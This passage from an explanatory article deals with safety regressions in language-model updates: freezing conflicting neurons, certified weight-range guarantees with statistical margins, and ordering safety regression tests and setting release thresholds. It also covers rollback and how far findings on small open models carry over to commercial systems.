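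To try to prevent these side effects, the researchers looked for neurons (individual units in the network) whose increased activity reduces one risk but raises another. They kept the weights of 52 to 165 such neurons fixed while training the defence. In five cases, doing so offset 35% to 196% of the unwanted increase in risk, where more than 100% means that the risk ended below its original level. Each defence still met its own target. Like CTDR, the method has shown encouraging results on selected cases, but there is no guarantee that it will work for the next update.

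### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do offer a guarantee. Before an update, they calculate a region of possible weights within which the model's score on an old task cannot fall below a chosen limit. In the simplest version, the region sets a minimum and maximum value for each weight. Suppose a weight is now 0.30 and may range from 0.28 to 0.35. If an update would move it to 0.40, the developer sets it to 0.35 instead. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, because it depends only on the final weights.

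To find the box, they calculate the worst result that any combination of permitted weights could produce on a set of test examples, and then enlarge the box as far as the limit allows. A finite test set may be unrepresentative, so they add a safety margin. For a score between 0 and 1, it is

margin = √( ln(1/β) ÷ (2N) )

where N is the number of test examples and β the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is about 0.039. To promise an error rate of at most 20%, the developer has to show that no weights in the box give more than 16.1% errors on the test set. With 10,000 examples the limit would be 18.8%.

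The guarantee covers only the average score on one defined task, for examples from the same source as the test set. It does not cover new kinds of jailbreak, because attackers deliberately look for requests unlike those in the test. It also does not ensure that the update achieves anything, since a box too small for any weight to move would satisfy it. A developer who wants to protect several tasks must keep the weights inside all the boxes at once, which leaves less room for each later update.

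So far the method works on small problems. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on a small image network, on the last layer of a larger one, and on single layers that classify hate speech or sentiment using the fixed output of a language model. In deeper networks, the worst-case calculation becomes too pessimistic, and the box can leave the early layers with almost no freedom to change. The method is therefore still far from providing a useful guarantee for all the weights of a chatbot.

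It might be practical much sooner for safety classifiers. A small probe that reads a language model's internal activity, like the first stage of Fable 5.1's cyber filter, resembles the single layers in these tests. A developer could retrain such a probe on a new attack and guarantee its average accuracy on known attacks. The guarantee would no longer hold once the developer changed the main model, because the probe would then receive different inputs.

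### A safety regression test

Without a guarantee that earlier protections still hold after an update, the developer has to check by rerunning old safety tests, which is called safety regression testing. Natanzi and Tang list these tests among the defences against harmful fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues recommended that developers audit every fine-tuned model and hold back those that fail.

An update to the weights can affect any behaviour, so the developer should rerun the tests for every protection it has added. For example, removing what Llama-3.2-1B had learned about invented authors made it less safe, although that update had no obvious connection to safety. The tests should include direct requests, determined attempts to extract data, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The developer should run them on the exact version it will release, after any quantisation and with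 the product's real system prompt. It should also run them with the outer filters off, since a filter can hide a loss of protection in the model itself. If only a classifier has changed, the developer can postpone the model's own tests but should still test the whole product without delay.

The order affects how quickly the developer finds a problem. If it stops at the first failure, it saves the most time on average by starting with the tests that have the highest

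chance of failure ÷ cost of the test

Suppose an automated test takes one hour and has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that blocks release, while a session with human attackers takes 40 hours and has a 20% chance. Running the automated test first takes 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37 hours on average, and the other order takes 40 + 0.8 × 1 = 40.8 hours. In practice, the developer would first check that the update fixes its intended problem, because there is no reason to release one that does not. The developer would then run automated tests for the most serious harms and for protections that similar updates have damaged before. After that, it would carry out adaptive attacks and expert review, and then release the update to a small share of users.

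It is harder to decide how large a loss should block the release, and the Relative Regression Rate is a poor guide for grave harms. If a model without protection answers 50% of requests for help with a biological weapon, a defence cuts this to 2%, and a later update raises it to 7%, the rate is 5 ÷ 48. The model has lost only about 10% of its gain, but it now gives three and a half times as many dangerous answers. For such harms, the developer should set a limit on the failure rate itself. For stereotyping, where one bad answer matters less, the developer could reasonably accept losing a few per cent of the earlier gain in return for an important repair.

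The developer should also require evidence that the loss is small enough. If the old version fails 20 of 1,000 requests and the new one fails 30, the difference is not statistically significant, but the true rise could still be about two percentage points, which would double the failure rate. A developer that can accept a rise of at most one point should test more before releasing the update. For the most serious harms, where the limit is much lower, this takes thousands of requests.

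Strict limits cause false alarms. If a developer runs 50 tests and each has a 5% chance of failing by accident, at least one will fail 92% of the time. Repeating the failed test with new requests usually shows whether the loss is real, whereas ignoring the failure because "one test always fails" would defeat the purpose of the limits.

Blocking an update leaves the fault it was meant to repair in place. If an update closes a serious jailbreak but makes the model less fair, the developer might release it and repair the fairness loss soon afterwards. If it closes the jailbreak but makes the model more helpful to weapon builders, the developer should keep the old version and use an outer filter against the jailbreak in the meantime. When a loss appears only after release, the developer can return to the previous version if it still exists, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Natanzi and Tang list the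 lack of a way to roll back as a weakness of a deployed system.

### From small open models to commercial systems

ConflictEval's 40% figure does not measure the risk that an update to ChatGPT or Claude will undo an earlier one. The largest of the six models tested has 8 billion parameters, and Meng and colleagues applied each defence as a separate round of training aimed at a single goal. Large developers can mix examples for many goals into the same round, and can notice and correct a weakened protection before release. They also change outer filters more readily than model weights, and a new filter does not change the protections inside the model.

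Larger models might also have fewer conflicts. In ConflictEval, the three smaller models had 34 conflicts in total and the three larger ones had 23. But most of that difference comes from the Llama family, where the smaller model had 10 conflicts and the larger one had 3. The Llama and Gemma pairs differ in both generation and size, so these results don't justify extending the trend to models hundreds of times larger.

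Commercial models lose earlier protection even at the largest scale, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.1 Instant on mental health and with its GPT-6.2 models on jailbreaks. OpenAI changed many other things between versions, so these cases do not show whether a later defence caused the regressions. A developer could test this by applying two safety updates to one commercial model in both orders and publishing the scores for every risk at each step. It already has the models and the tests, so the main extra work would be a few more rounds of fine-tuning.

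The results apply much more directly to companies that adapt open models. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model to give safer dosing advice, and later makes it forget a patient's details, is doing almost exactly what Meng and colleagues did. The supplier probably also has fewer staff to notice that the first protection has weakened.
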